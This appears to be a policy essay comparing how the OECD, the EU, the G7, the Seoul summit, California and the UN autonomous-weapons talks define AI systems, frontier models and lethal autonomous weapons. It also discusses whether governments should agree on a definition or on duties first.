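The OECD defines an "AI system" as a machine that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and this definition has spread widely. The OECD, whose members include the United States, Britain and most EU countries but not China, first defined the term in 2019 and adopted this wording in November 2023. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI use nearly the same words.

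Timing helped, because the OECD revised its text while negotiators were still working on both the act and the convention. Many of the same governments took part in all three. The AI Act's preamble also calls for close alignment with international organizations' work, so that other countries will accept the definition more easily. Above all, agreeing committed governments to very little, because the OECD text is a recommendation and a government that adopts the definition can still decide what AI developers must do.

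The definition is meant to separate AI from ordinary software, so it doesn't single out advanced models. A spam filter trained on examples and model A both qualify because both infer outputs from inputs. The definition allows for different degrees of autonomy and adaptation after deployment, but it sets no minimum for either and doesn't mention scale or ability. A clause about advanced models would have forced governments to decide which companies to burden.

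The definition also spread mostly among governments that already cooperated. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention, five of them Latin American and the others high-income OECD members. None came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

International texts on advanced AI have been vaguer. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023 for organizations developing "the most advanced AI systems". These include "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", but the code gives no test, so each organization decides for itself whether it qualifies. The first reports under the code, which the OECD published in 2025, came from the Canadian telephone company Telus as well as from OpenAI and Google. Such vague wording does no harm in a voluntary scheme,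 but a regulator couldn't use it to fine anyone.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition matches the Bletchley description, except that it adds systems and omits narrow AI.

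The EU and 27 countries, not including China, tried to go further at Seoul, saying they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit, in February 2025, produced no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general statement. The Seoul effort is the closest governments have come to a common test for dangerous models, and it failed even though the countries involved are mostly on good terms.

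The United Nations has not yet defined frontier models. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution limits both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI but doesn't distinguish frontier models from other AI.

### How California could adopt a common definition

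In California, a common definition could enter the law through the yearly review of the state's three frontier definitions. The California Department of Technology sets out what it must consider:

- similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards or in federal law, regulations or guidance
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
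- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it
- how simple that is to work out
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

California's law gives federal definitions more weight than international ones. The department "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation as far as that fits the purposes of California's law, but it only has to take international standards into account. The presidential order's "covered frontier model" probably doesn't trigger the duty to align, because the order sets up a voluntary scheme and is neither a statute nor a regulation. The department might still have to consider it as guidance.

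The EU's 10^25 threshold is not covered by the first item on the list, which refers to international standards, because it belongs to another jurisdiction's legislation. The department could still consider it, for example because a company or academic recommended it. But if an international standards body published a method for counting compute, the department would have to take that method into account. This seems the easiest way for part of a common definition to reach American law.

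The last three criteria favor different designs. Developers know their compute early, while outsiders can more easily check revenue or, after release, benchmark results. The department must therefore decide which criterion matters most, or recommend a combination.

The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's page for the review, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filed report. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of the governor's report, warned that state agencies may lack the capacity or knowledge to update definitions well. It recommended regular reviews, fixed procedures, and making someone competent, with enough resources, responsible for updates. California adopted the regular reviews but left decisions about updates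 to the legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world. Those choices could also leave American states with different definitions. New York and Illinois copied California's wording into their own statutes, so if California changed its definition to match an international one, the other two would keep the old wording until they amended their statutes.

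### Two readings of the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have argued for more than a decade about how to define lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus.

The first formal meeting on autonomous weapons took place in November 2017. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, reports that disagreements over how to define autonomy took up most of the five days. Britain's definition required a weapon to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that, so rules based on this definition would have covered none of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomy by whether a weapon could select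 and attack targets by itself, which some existing weapons could. DIIS concluded that regulation would keep falling behind the technology without basic agreement on a definition.

Defense One (2017) suggested a different explanation. At the same meeting, Russia said it would not follow any international ban, moratorium or regulation on such weapons, and argued that defining them was too hard and not yet necessary. Several people who attended thought Russia wanted the lack of progress, which would make the missing definition a pretext.

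States were later able to keep drafting because they didn't have to decide in advance whether the result would be a treaty. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the unfinished draft, and a year later more than 70 were.

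On September 4, 2026, the group adopted a characterization by consensus. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

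The wording is still open to interpretation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, compares it with earlier drafts that required the components to be functionally integrated. Those drafts would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text only requires components to operate together, so a loose network of sensors and computers might count as part of a weapon. On the other hand, SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that an earlier version would have excluded AI systems that only recommend targets to people. Lawmakers face a similar problem when they decide where an AI model ends and the system around it begins.

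In November, the convention's review conference had to decide whether to start negotiating, as seven countries had proposed. It instead gave the talks two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without any commitment to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, also named the United States, India and Israel as key opponents, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

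The result favors the pretext explanation. States agreed on a characterization in September but still didn't agree to negotiate in November. The agreed wording also closely resembles a 2012 US military directive, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *So just what is a killer robot*, from the US Air Force's Air University, identifies the directive as the source of the most common definition. Governments therefore had a usable starting point before the formal talks began.

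The test is imperfect, though, because a characterization with gaps is not a treaty definition, and a government could reasonably worry about which of its sensors and computers a treaty would cover. The two explanations also overlap. DIIS observed that states' definitions reflected their technology and strategic interests, so a government that plans to build a weapon has a reason to dispute any wording that would cover that weapon.

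The same thing could happen with frontier models. A government whose companies get strong results from little compute would benefit from a high compute threshold and might resist a capability test. One whose companies rely on very large training runs would have the opposite incentive. Arguments about whether to count synthetic data could then go on for years because governments are protecting their own companies.

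Unlike with weapons, governments can begin working toward a common definition of frontier AI without consensus. Three American states, for example, now share a definition because two copied it from the third.

### What to agree on first

Some people would settle the definition first. *Legal Considerations* argues that nobody can enforce a rule for a category of products without a way to tell which products belong to it. This is clearly right for a duty backed by large fines. Belfield's agency would also need an agreed threshold to certify that a country was monitoring the right training runs.

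Others would start with the duties and describe the models only roughly. Schwab and colleagues think governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Brundage and colleagues say the choice of threshold makes little difference to their basic proposal for audits, as long as governments can change the threshold later. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need to define a class of AI models to do that, although their statement has no means of enforcement.

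Which order makes sense depends largely on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose several governments agree to warn each other within 72 hours when someone steals the weights of a highly capable model. An unnecessary warning about a mediocre model would waste only an hour of the other governments' time, so a rough description of the models covered is enough. Now suppose they agree that no company may train a frontier model without permission. A company that misjudged its status could lose months of work or break the law, and governments would suspect each other of classifying their own companies' models too leniently. That agreement needs an exact definition and a way to check whether a model meets it.

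The third approach is to let voluntary practice converge. Hodes predicts that this will create market expectations that work much like regulation, and the similar duties in the American state laws and the EU code give this view some support. But convergence mostly affects companies that take part. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the EU code by January 2026. A small developer like D's would have even less reason to join.

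The most pessimistic view is that geopolitical rivalry will block all of this. The Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite argues that this rivalry rules out binding commitments and that international institutions lack the power to enforce them. Leicht adds that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. The weapons talks and the failure of the Seoul thresholds support the pessimists on binding rules.

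The objections to a common definition are less convincing when applied to modest technical agreements. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley description of frontier AI, and banks from both countries appear on the same list of global systemically important banks. A common form for reporting compute would not require any government to trust another's judgment or give up its own threshold. The EU, Britain and willing American states could start using one without waiting for the US federal government or China.

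The pessimists' own argument is a reason to do this early. Serious coordination may have to wait for a crisis, but Chatham House expects it to work only where governments already have institutions to build on. If a model like D caused that crisis, officials would need to find similar models within days. The search would go much faster if they had already agreed on which tests to run and how to report the results.
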